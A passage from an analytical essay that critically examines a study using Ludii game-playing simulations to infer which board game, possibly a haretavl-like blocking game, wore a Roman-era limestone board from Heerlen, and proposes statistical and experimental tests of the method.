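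Suppose an accident smoothed the stone along one of the 15 edges of board 6, chosen at random. Four of those edges are diagonals, and because the board is symmetrical, a game that matches wear on one diagonal can match wear on any of them after a reflection. The accident therefore has a 4 in 15 chance, about 27%, of producing wear that matches one of these games. On this rough calculation, even if play were certain to produce a match, a match would multiply the odds that play, rather than this kind of accident, caused the wear by at most 15/4, or 3.75.

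The real figure is probably lower. The criteria treat a diagonal and the two sides next to it as hard to tell apart. If damage to any of the three would have counted as wear on the diagonal, the chance rises to 12 in 15, and the match improves the odds by a quarter at most. Also, if the smooth zone had been on the centre line, the team would presumably have looked for games with heavy play there, and might well have found some.

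Jeneson's argument that the rules explain the wear has the same weakness, because the team kept those rules for explaining it. Piette's remark to Nollet about the striking resemblance to later Scandinavian games has it too, because most of the candidate rules came from those games.

The case that people played a game on the block therefore rests mainly on its shape and the abrasion beside its lines, and the simulated games add little to it.

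### Was it a blocking game?

Here the simulations have more to contribute, because the surface of the stone does not reveal what kind of game people played. All nine matches are versions of haretavl. But so are 112 of the 130 configurations. If the type of game made no difference and the nine matches were a random draw from the list, the chance that all of them would be versions of haretavl is

112/130 × 111/129 × … × 104/122 ≈ 0.25

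So a result like this would turn up by luck about one time in four.

The study tested too few alternatives to rule out alignment games. At most 18 configurations were alignment games, and none matched. If each had a probability p of matching, the chance that all 18 would fail is (1 − p)¹⁸, which falls to 5% when p is about 15%. The 95% upper bound on the match rate for alignment games is therefore about 15%. Nine of the 112 haretavl versions (8%) matched, so the results are consistent with alignment games fitting the stone nearly twice as often as blocking games do.

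The bound may be higher still. The 18 configurations are probably three rulesets on six boards each. If one of those rulesets was another blocking game, such as jänes soppi, only 12 alignment configurations remain and the bound rises to 22%.

These figures are only illustrative because they treat the configurations as independent, but a ruleset will often pass on both of two similar boards or fail on both. If the nine matches are equivalent to only two independent ones, a four-against-two game and a three-against-two game, the chance of getting only haretavl versions by luck is 74% rather than 25%.

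How the list of rulesets was compiled also matters. Matthew Stephenson, one of the computer scientists on the team, told Flinders University that they ran the simulations repeatedly, "adjusting rules each time" to see which movements would reproduce the friction. He may only have meant that they moved from one ruleset to the next. But if they added new variants after seeing which ones came close, the list was already partly fitted to the wear, and a high number of matches among blocking games is even weaker evidence about the rules.

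### What the wear adds

Bayes' rule separates the contribution of the wear from what one believed beforehand. For these two types of game it is

odds after = odds before × P(match | blocking) / P(match | alignment)

where "odds" means the probability of a blocking game divided by that of an alignment game. The final ratio is the contribution of the wear. The top of it is about 8%. The bottom is unknown, so the table tries three values.

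| Probability of a blocking game beforehand | Afterwards, if 1% of alignment games match | If 5% match | If 15% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 29% | 12% |
| 50% | 89% | 62% | 35% |
| 86% | 98% | 91% | 77% |

The 86% in the bottom row is the share of haretavl versions on the study's list, which is high because haretavl has more options to vary. Nobody meant it as an estimate of what the Romans played. Someone who used it as one would be fairly confident of a blocking game in every column, mostly because they started at 86%. There is firm evidence that the Romans played alignment games and none that they played blocking games, so someone might instead start at 20%. They would then favour a blocking game only if alignment games hardly ever match.

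The table also leaves out games that are neither blocking nor alignment games, including dice games and games that died out. If some of those would wear the stone in the same way, every figure in the table is too high.

The board's layout is a better argument than the count. On board 6, a hare in the top left corner, a3, can leave only through a2 or b3, and the diagonal joins those two points. A dog guarding the corner can therefore switch from one exit to the other in a single move along the diagonal. In an alignment game on this board, the only straight rows of three lie along the rim, so players have a reason to gather there, and the diagonals are mainly shortcuts. If the playouts confirm this, alignment games fail on board 6 for a reason that also applies to those the team did not test.

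The published edge counts could help determine how far the 18 alignment configurations were from meeting the criteria. Wide misses would be much stronger evidence for a blocking game than near misses, although both count as zero matches.

### Earlier and later parallels

Because so much depends on the starting probability, the history of blocking games matters at least as much as the simulations. No Roman text describes a blocking game. According to Crist and colleagues, dictionaries trace such games in Denmark back to the eighteenth century.

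The boards are older. Archaeologists have found the distinctive haretavl board from fourteenth-century Latvia and from tenth- or eleventh-century Dublin. In both places it appears on the same object as a nine men's morris board, so there is little doubt that it was for a game. The Dublin board still dates from roughly five centuries after the end of Roman Coriovallum.

Roman-era graffiti may supply some of the missing evidence for Roman blocking games. Boards scratched in Rome, and at Didyma and Aphrodisias in Turkey, have the same geometries as the boards of three later blocking games: the French *jeu des gendarmes et du voleur* ("policemen and thief"), the Italian *gioco dell'orso* ("the bear game") and the Greek *to kinégi tou lagoú* ("the hare hunt"). Schädler himself relied on similar diagrams from Augst when he proposed a Roman origin for bear games, so his doubts about the Heerlen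 stone need not extend to Roman blocking games in general.

People can play different games on the same pattern. The square of the Funen hare board, for example, is also a common board for three men's morris. Romans could have used a board with this pattern for blocking games, alignment games or both. The graffiti make it plausible that Romans played blocking games but don't show that they did.

Véronique Dasen, an archaeologist at the University of Fribourg who led a research project on Greek and Roman play, is more enthusiastic than Schädler. She called the study "groundbreaking" in Science News and said that until now there had been no evidence that the Romans knew this type of game. She noted that the names of blocking games in several European languages often liken them to hunting. She also pointed out that games can last for centuries and sometimes appear and then disappear. The five-century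 gap is therefore less of a problem, because a game can survive without leaving a record. But a medieval game may also have no Roman ancestor, which makes the later parallels less useful.

Barbara Carè, who studies ancient games at the University of Lausanne, told Larson (2026, *How researchers learned the rules of an ancient Roman board game*) that researchers can use the games database to find families of similar games, and may try to trace a game from a basic ancient form to a more developed one. She was commenting on this general approach and did not endorse the nine rulesets.

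The historical parallels also support at most a family of games, rather than one set of rules. Standard haretavl is the best-documented version, but only versions with two hares fit the wear, and Crist and colleagues cite no historical example of those. The history makes one set of rules more plausible and the wear favours another, so it would be a mistake to count both in full as support for the four-against-two game.

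### How old is the game?

The wear cannot date the stone, and the late Roman date is based only on the town's history. Someone in the Middle Ages could have cut the lines into a reused piece of Roman limestone. Europeans certainly played blocking games by then, so a match with haretavl fits a medieval date at least as well as a Roman one.

Schädler's doubt about the stone's origin matters most for the claim that blocking games are older than previously thought. Even conclusive evidence that the stone was used for a blocking game would support that claim only if the lines are Roman.

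The article's abstract describes the result as "potentially extending" the history of these games. But Leiden University wrote that the study shows people used the stone as a game in Roman times, and Crist told Scientific American that it is the earliest example of such a game in Europe. Archaeology Magazine's *Archaeologists Use AI to Decipher How Romans Played Board Game* (2026) dates the origin of blocking games to 1,500 to 1,700 years ago, which is Leiden's estimate for when someone worked the stone. A securely dated Roman board would show only that the games were at least as old as the board.

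### Were these the exact rules?

Archaeologists call it *equifinality* when different causes leave the same trace. The nine matches are an example, since they differ in their boards, starting positions and numbers of pieces but all fit the wear. Crist and colleagues accept that games they have not identified might fit too, and that players could have used many different rulesets on the stone. They call the four-against-two game a likely candidate.

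Soemers told Maastricht University that we cannot be sure the Romans played by precisely the rules Ludii found, because it "will always find game rules". Only the comparison with the wear could narrow the list, and that comparison was coarse. Edge use on board 6 consists of 15 percentages, 14 of which can vary freely, and the criteria restrict them with a handful of inequalities. A great many patterns satisfy those inequalities, and more than one ruleset can produce each pattern.

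The wear may also be the sum of several games. Here are two invented games on board 6, where a diagonal needs at least 13.3% of the moves and the centre line may have no more than 6.7%:

| | Worn diagonal | Centre line | Fits the stone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game X | 20% | 8% | No, the centre line is too busy |
| Game Y | 8% | 4% | No, the diagonal is too quiet |
| Half of all moves from each | 14% | 6% | Yes, if the other edges also meet the criteria |

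Neither game would meet the criteria, but a household that played both could have worn the stone this way. Failing the criteria therefore shows only that a game did not produce the wear on its own. People could still have played it there along with other games, and this applies to three men's morris. Any mixture of the three games that matched on board 6 would also meet the criteria, so we cannot tell from the wear whether people had one favourite game or rotated among the three.

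Some information never reached the stone in the first place. Wear does not preserve the order of the moves or the owner of each piece. Four dogs and two hares rub the surface in the same way as three pieces on each side, unless the different numbers lead the players to use different lines. Other rules leave little or no trace that anyone could distinguish:

| Rule | Possible effect on the wear |
|---|---|
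| Scoring | Counting moves rewards a quick win, which might favour shorter routes. Otherwise the players use the same lines. |
| Stakes | None directly, though players with money on the game may take more care. |
| Swapping roles | None if the players also swap seats. Otherwise the two ends of the board wear more evenly. |
| Who moves first | Probably small, since the matching games include both versions. |
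| Placing pieces at the start | Almost none. |

Several reports nevertheless treated the rules as settled. Maastricht University wrote that "we know the rules", and that the winner was the Roman player who blocked the opponent in the fewest moves. Smithsonian Magazine referred to nine rule sets "in the database", which makes them sound like recorded games, although the researchers created them by varying recorded games. Popular Science had a confident headline but conceded that we may never know the exact rules.

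The fewest-moves rule comes from the reconstruction, and its closest source among the games in the study is gioco dell'orso. Filling gaps like this is acceptable, because a published game needs a complete set of rules to be playable.

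## Checking the method and applying it to other boards

Researchers could resolve many of these doubts by testing the method. The easiest tests need only the published files, while the hardest need limestone and people willing to play on it for weeks.

### What the published files allow

In 2024 Crist and colleagues deposited seven files containing the simulation data, the software needed to repeat the work and the 3D model of the stone. The largest file is about 8.9 GB. If it holds all 130,000 playouts, each takes up about 68 kB on average. A list of edge counts would take up far less space, so the file probably records the moves. The article's drawings number the lines on all six boards, which should help other researchers match the counts to the lines.

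With complete records, a reader could look up who won each playout, how long it lasted and how often games ended in a draw. They could also test whether the alignment step created the busy diagonal by choosing each game's orientation from a random half of its moves and counting only the other half. If the moves fall on the four diagonals at random, the chosen diagonal will get about 25% of the counted diagonal moves. If the players favour one diagonal within a game, its share will stay above 25%. Shuffling the playouts before aligning them would show how much the result depends on which game comes first.

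A second team could use the 3D model to measure the wear without knowing which rules matched it. They could estimate the original surface from the unworn areas, measure how far the stone drops below it beside each line, and rank the lines by wear. This would be difficult because nobody knows how flat the mason left the top. But comparing the simulations with this ranking would be fairer than comparing them with a judgement by people who had already seen the results.

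Repeating the simulations takes longer. At 30 moves per game and one second per move, as assumed earlier, the nine matching configurations would take one processor about three days. The counts would not be identical, because the agents' moves depend partly on chance and on the speed of the computer. The important check is whether the same nine still meet the criteria.

### A recovery test

None of this shows whether the method can identify a game. That requires testing it on wear from a known game, which is easiest to get by simulation. The article's main text reports no such test, but one could run as follows.

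1. Pick one configuration as the true game and take its playouts, preferably from a weaker agent than the one that played the candidates.
2. Give the imaginary players some habits, such as a preference for one side of the board in half their games.
3. Turn the edge use u(e) into wear w(e) = u(e) × r(e) + b(e). Here r(e) is a random factor for how hard people pressed along that edge, and b(e) is unevenness that the mason left behind.
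4. Reduce the result to what an archaeologist could see, such as heavy, light or barely detectable wear, and blur together lines that lie very close to each other.
5. Run the selection and record which types of game match.

The test is easier if the true game stays on the list of candidates. Removing the game and its close variants makes the test harder and more realistic, because the game people played at Coriovallum may not be on the list either.

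Crist and colleagues wrote their six criteria for one stone, but a recovery test needs a general rule for turning any pattern of wear into criteria. For example, a line with barely detectable wear might be allowed no more than the mean edge use. Such a rule would also be useful in itself, because it would replace case-by-case judgement.

Here are invented results for 300 simulated stones:

| What wore the stone | Only blocking games match | At least one alignment game matches | Nothing matches |
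|---|---|---|---|
| A blocking game (100 stones) | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| An alignment game (100 stones) | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Something other than play (100 stones) | 30 | 10 | 60 |

The Coriovallum result belongs in the first column of numbers. In this example, that result is three times as likely after a blocking game as after an alignment game, and twice as likely as after an accident. Someone who started out thinking all three causes equally likely should now give a blocking game a 55% probability.

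The 60 hits mean little unless they are compared with the false matches below them. If 55 of the stones worn by alignment games had also matched only blocking games, the result would hardly favour either type. That could easily happen because at least 86% of the candidates on the list are blocking games, so the test should also be run on a balanced list.

With 100 stones in each row, the threefold ratio could plausibly be between 2 and 4.6. Using 1,000 stones per row would narrow the range to between 2.6 and 3.4, with almost no extra work once the playouts exist. The tester can also increase the noise until the method fails, then ask whether the real stone is noisier than the level at which it failed.

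### More alignment games and invented rules

The number of simulated stones matters less than the number of games used to simulate them, and the study includes few alignment games. Crist told Science News that the team also tried two pieces against two, which suggests that some of the 18 configurations outside the haretavl family were also blocking games.

Researchers could easily make more alignment games by varying three men's morris in the same ways as haretavl. If 36 independent alignment configurations all failed to match, the 95% upper bound on their match rate would drop to 8%, the rate for haretavl. A bound of 5% would require 59 configurations, and a bound of 1% would require 299, which would need about 104 days on one processor.

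Other types of game are worth testing too. The games historian Thierry Depaulis divides games of pure skill into nine classes, in a classification included in the report by Browne and colleagues. The Coriovallum study tried two of them. Traversal games, in which players try to get their pieces across the board, would suit the pattern and need little more than a new winning condition.

Invented rulesets are a more precise control because a researcher can change one thing at a time. For example, a researcher could keep the favoured game's four pieces against two and their starting positions, and change only the goal. The side with two pieces might now win by reaching the opposite side, or the side with four by making a row of three. If these games match the wear on the stone just as well, the match comes from the board and the starting positions, and the wear provides little evidence about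 whether people were trying to block each other.

People can also supply rules. In *Experimental interpretation of ancient games through playtesting* (Tsilogiannis, Konstantakis and Vosinakis, 2026), participants invented rules for ludus latrunculorum, refined them and passed them on to later groups. The resulting games had recurring features much like those in scholars' reconstructions. This doesn't show that the reconstructions are right, since modern players and scholars may share ideas about what a board game should be. But repeating the exercise with copies of the Coriovallum stone would produce candidates that do not come from the Ludii database, and would show how often people who have never heard of haretavl invent a blocking game for this pattern.

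### Other agents and other thresholds

Random agents need the least computation of any control. In 2019, Piette and colleagues measured 3,438 random playouts per second for Mu Torere, a Maori blocking game on a small board. At that speed, 130,000 playouts would take about 38 seconds.

Random play also gives a baseline. In the long run, a single piece wandering at random crosses every edge equally often, whatever the shape of the board, because it visits each site in proportion to the number of lines that meet there and leaves along each of those lines equally often. Other pieces in the way make this less exact, but edge use should still be fairly even. So if random agents produce a diagonal with twice the mean edge use, the likely causes are the starting positions, short games or the alignment step. A matching configuration is interesting only if purposeful agents produce the pattern and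 random ones do not.

Between the two extremes, researchers could try UCT and an alpha-beta agent that looks only two moves ahead, as a stand-in for a beginner. UCT is a natural choice because *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* describes a plan to use Monte Carlo tree search throughout the Digital Ludeme Project, with self-play to teach it simple patterns. If the results from all these agents point to blocking games, the conclusion depends much less on which agent plays most like a Roman.

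Faster agents would also let researchers test more candidate rulesets. According to *Strategic Features for General Games* (2021), the project expected that Ludii might have to evaluate up to a million of them in five years. Playing 1,000 games with each ruleset at one second per move would take a single processor about 950 years.

Changing the thresholds takes almost no effort, but researchers still need a way to decide which values to trust. They could use the simulated stones to find the thresholds that best recover known games, fix those values, and only then apply them to the stone from Heerlen.

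### Rubbing limestone with glass

Every test so far assumes that moving counters along a line wears the stone beside it. The article's main text describes the comparisons with a fresh break and an inscription, but no experiment to check this assumption.

In the basic experiment, someone smooths a block of the limestone, cuts a line into it, and has a machine push a weighted glass counter back and forth. After 100, 1,000, 10,000 and more passes, they scan the surface and look at the grains under a microscope. They repeat this with counters of stone and bone, on clean and on dusty surfaces.

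Knowing how many passes it takes to smooth a zone visibly would make it much easier to judge whether play is a believable cause. In a game of 25 moves, a diagonal with 13.3% of the edge use gets about 3.3 passes. If visible smoothing takes 10,000 passes, it would require about 3,000 games, or four years at two games a day. If it takes a million, it would require 300,000 games, or 82 years at ten games a day. A machine making one pass a second would reach 10,000 in under three hours and a million in 12 days.

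The result may depend on grit. Clean glass may wear the stone too slowly, and dust under the counter would speed up the wear but might leave scratches, whereas the smooth zone has levelled grains and no scratches. The case for play gets much weaker if no combination of counter and dust produces that surface in a reasonable number of passes. It gets stronger if a clean glass counter produces the surface in an afternoon, although a mason's fine abrasive would have to fail the same test before it could be ruled out as the cause.

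The experiment could also show how many more passes it takes to wear a strip visibly smooth than to produce wear that only a microscope reveals. That ratio could replace the arbitrary factor of two in the numerical criteria. The glass counters in the museum are also worth examining, since their undersides may be worn if Romans pushed them over limestone for years.

Volunteers should also play on copies of the stone, because a machine cannot show how people play. Filming them would reveal how often they slide counters rather than lift them, whether they favour one side, and how far their moves differ from the agents'.

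### Blind trials on worn boards

The most convincing test would be a blind trial of the whole procedure on a worn board whose game is known. The people who map the wear and choose the matching rules would learn which game was played only after committing to an answer.

Anyone who sees a familiar pattern, such as the one for nine men's morris, will guess the game, so the trial needs a pattern used for several games. A wheel with eight spokes would work well. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* notes that this design serves for Mu Torere and for round merels, a version of three men's morris, so it covers both a blocking game and an alignment game.

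One group could play Mu Torere on plaster copies of the wheel, which would wear faster than limestone, while another group plays a three-in-a-row game on other copies. A third person could rub a few more copies along one line without playing, to see how often the method identifies a game when none was played.

Suppose the organisers toss a coin to decide which game wears down each of ten boards. Someone guessing would get at least eight boards right about 5% of the time, and at least nine right about 1% of the time. Nine correct answers would be good evidence that the method can tell the two types apart, at least on fresh plaster.

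Old boards would be a harder test because they have been through centuries of weather and handling, but there are many to study. A census of merels boards cited in *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* lists around 100 designs and more than 2,500 examples from 43 countries. Where the rules are reasonably certain, researchers could at least check whether simulated play predicts the worn places better than chance.

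### Reconstruction without wear

Most ancient boards have no useful wear. The Digital Ludeme Project planned to reconstruct their games instead by entering what is known about the equipment, filling the gaps with rules that suit the time and place, and having agents play the results. The best candidates are both historically plausible and good to play. According to Ludii's release notes, the process has reconstructed almost 100 games.

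Evidence for historical plausibility comes from other games of the same culture and period, and from what is known about why people played. Quality of play is easier to compute. Agents can measure whether games last too long, favour one side or end in draws too often. Browne and colleagues also suggest measuring drama, the chance that the player who is behind will come back to win.

Such tests can catch mistakes in reconstructed rules. An 1811 translation of Linnaeus's notes on tablut, a relative of the Viking game hnefatafl, turned "likewise the king" into "except the king". The mistake gave the king's side a large advantage and remained in the standard reconstruction of hnefatafl for many years. A few hundred games between computer agents would have exposed the imbalance.

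This approach can go further with ludus latrunculorum, for which there is more evidence than a board pattern. *Games in the Ancient World*, a 2024 volume edited by Alessandro Pace, Tim Penn and Ulrich Schädler, describes boards ranging from 6 × 6 to 13 × 16 squares, often 8 × 8. Players tried to trap each enemy piece between two of their own. They could also win by leaving the opponent unable to move. If that is right, Romans already knew they could win a game this way, though in a game with captures. That should make a Roman blocking game somewhat less surprising.

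The remaining rules are in dispute. Browne and colleagues cite six reconstructions published between 1892 and 1999. According to *Ludus Latrunculorum Reconstructed*, scholars agree only on how to capture a piece, and few have tested their proposals. The paper tests several rulesets to see which lead to the strategies that Latin writers describe. In *Computational Approaches for Recognising and Reconstructing Ancient Games*, Crist, Piette and colleagues (2024) took documented rules from other games with the same kind of capture, tried them on known Roman boards and compared how the games played.

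Both studies can show that one set of rules plays better than another or fits the texts better. But people have enjoyed plenty of flawed games, and Browne and colleagues accept that a lopsided ruleset may be authentic. The four-against-two game fits the stone most often, but it favours the dogs so strongly that it would have scored poorly on a simple fairness test.

Wear can correct this kind of error because it comes from what people did on a particular board, whether or not the game was a good one. It cannot replace the other evidence, since too many rulesets fit the same wear. A sensible approach would be to use history and quality of play to estimate how plausible each ruleset is, then update those estimates using the wear.

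For latrunculorum itself, wear would probably add little evidence. An 8 × 8 board has 112 pairs of squares that share a side, so an average pair would get less than 1% of the moves. Differences in wear would be hard to see even if players slid their pieces.

### Which other objects would suit the method

The next board tested should have a surface soft enough to wear and pieces that people slid rather than lifted. The wear has to be uneven, because an evenly worn board fits almost any game in which pieces move over the whole board. A small board also helps, because people are more likely to play a short game well and each line gets a larger share of the moves.

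The board from Poprad in Slovakia, found in the tomb of a Germanic chieftain who had served in the Roman army, is too large for the method. Its wood may be soft enough to show wear, but the wear would be spread very thinly over at least 255 squares (17 × 15).

Roman graffiti are more promising. Véronique Dasen told Science News that archaeologists should reconsider whether some of them are boards for similar games that no text mentions. Many are small, and the same designs recur in different places. Comparing them would address one of the main weaknesses of the Coriovallum study, its reliance on a single board. A habit or an accident might explain a worn diagonal on one board, but is much less likely to explain the same diagonal on ten. But people often scratched these boards into floors and steps, where centuries of foot traffic have also worn the stone. Researchers would have to show that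 the stone is more worn beside the lines than a short distance away.

An engraving of a wheel with eight spokes at Assos in Turkey, about 2,300 years old, would make a good test case. Historians long assumed that people played round merels on it. A 2014 analysis found that the accepted rules allow endless cycles of moves, and some researchers now doubt that the engraving was a game. If the stone is soft enough and people haven't walked on it too much, wear could help determine whether it was.

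Éric Piette told Nollet that he would like to study a clay table from El-Mahasna in Egypt, now in the Royal Museums of Art and History in Brussels. It dates from between 3900 and 3700 BC and may be the oldest known game table, or it may be a table for offerings.

Clay can be soft enough to record wear, but choosing rules to test would be a serious problem. The Ludii database starts in 3500 BC, at least 200 years after the table was made, so all the candidates would come from later periods. They would be even less historically plausible than Danish hare games are at Coriovallum. If somebody made the table for a grave, people may never have played on it. The wear might still help with the simpler question of what the table was for, since small pieces sliding between fixed points should leave different marks from bowls set down in the middle.
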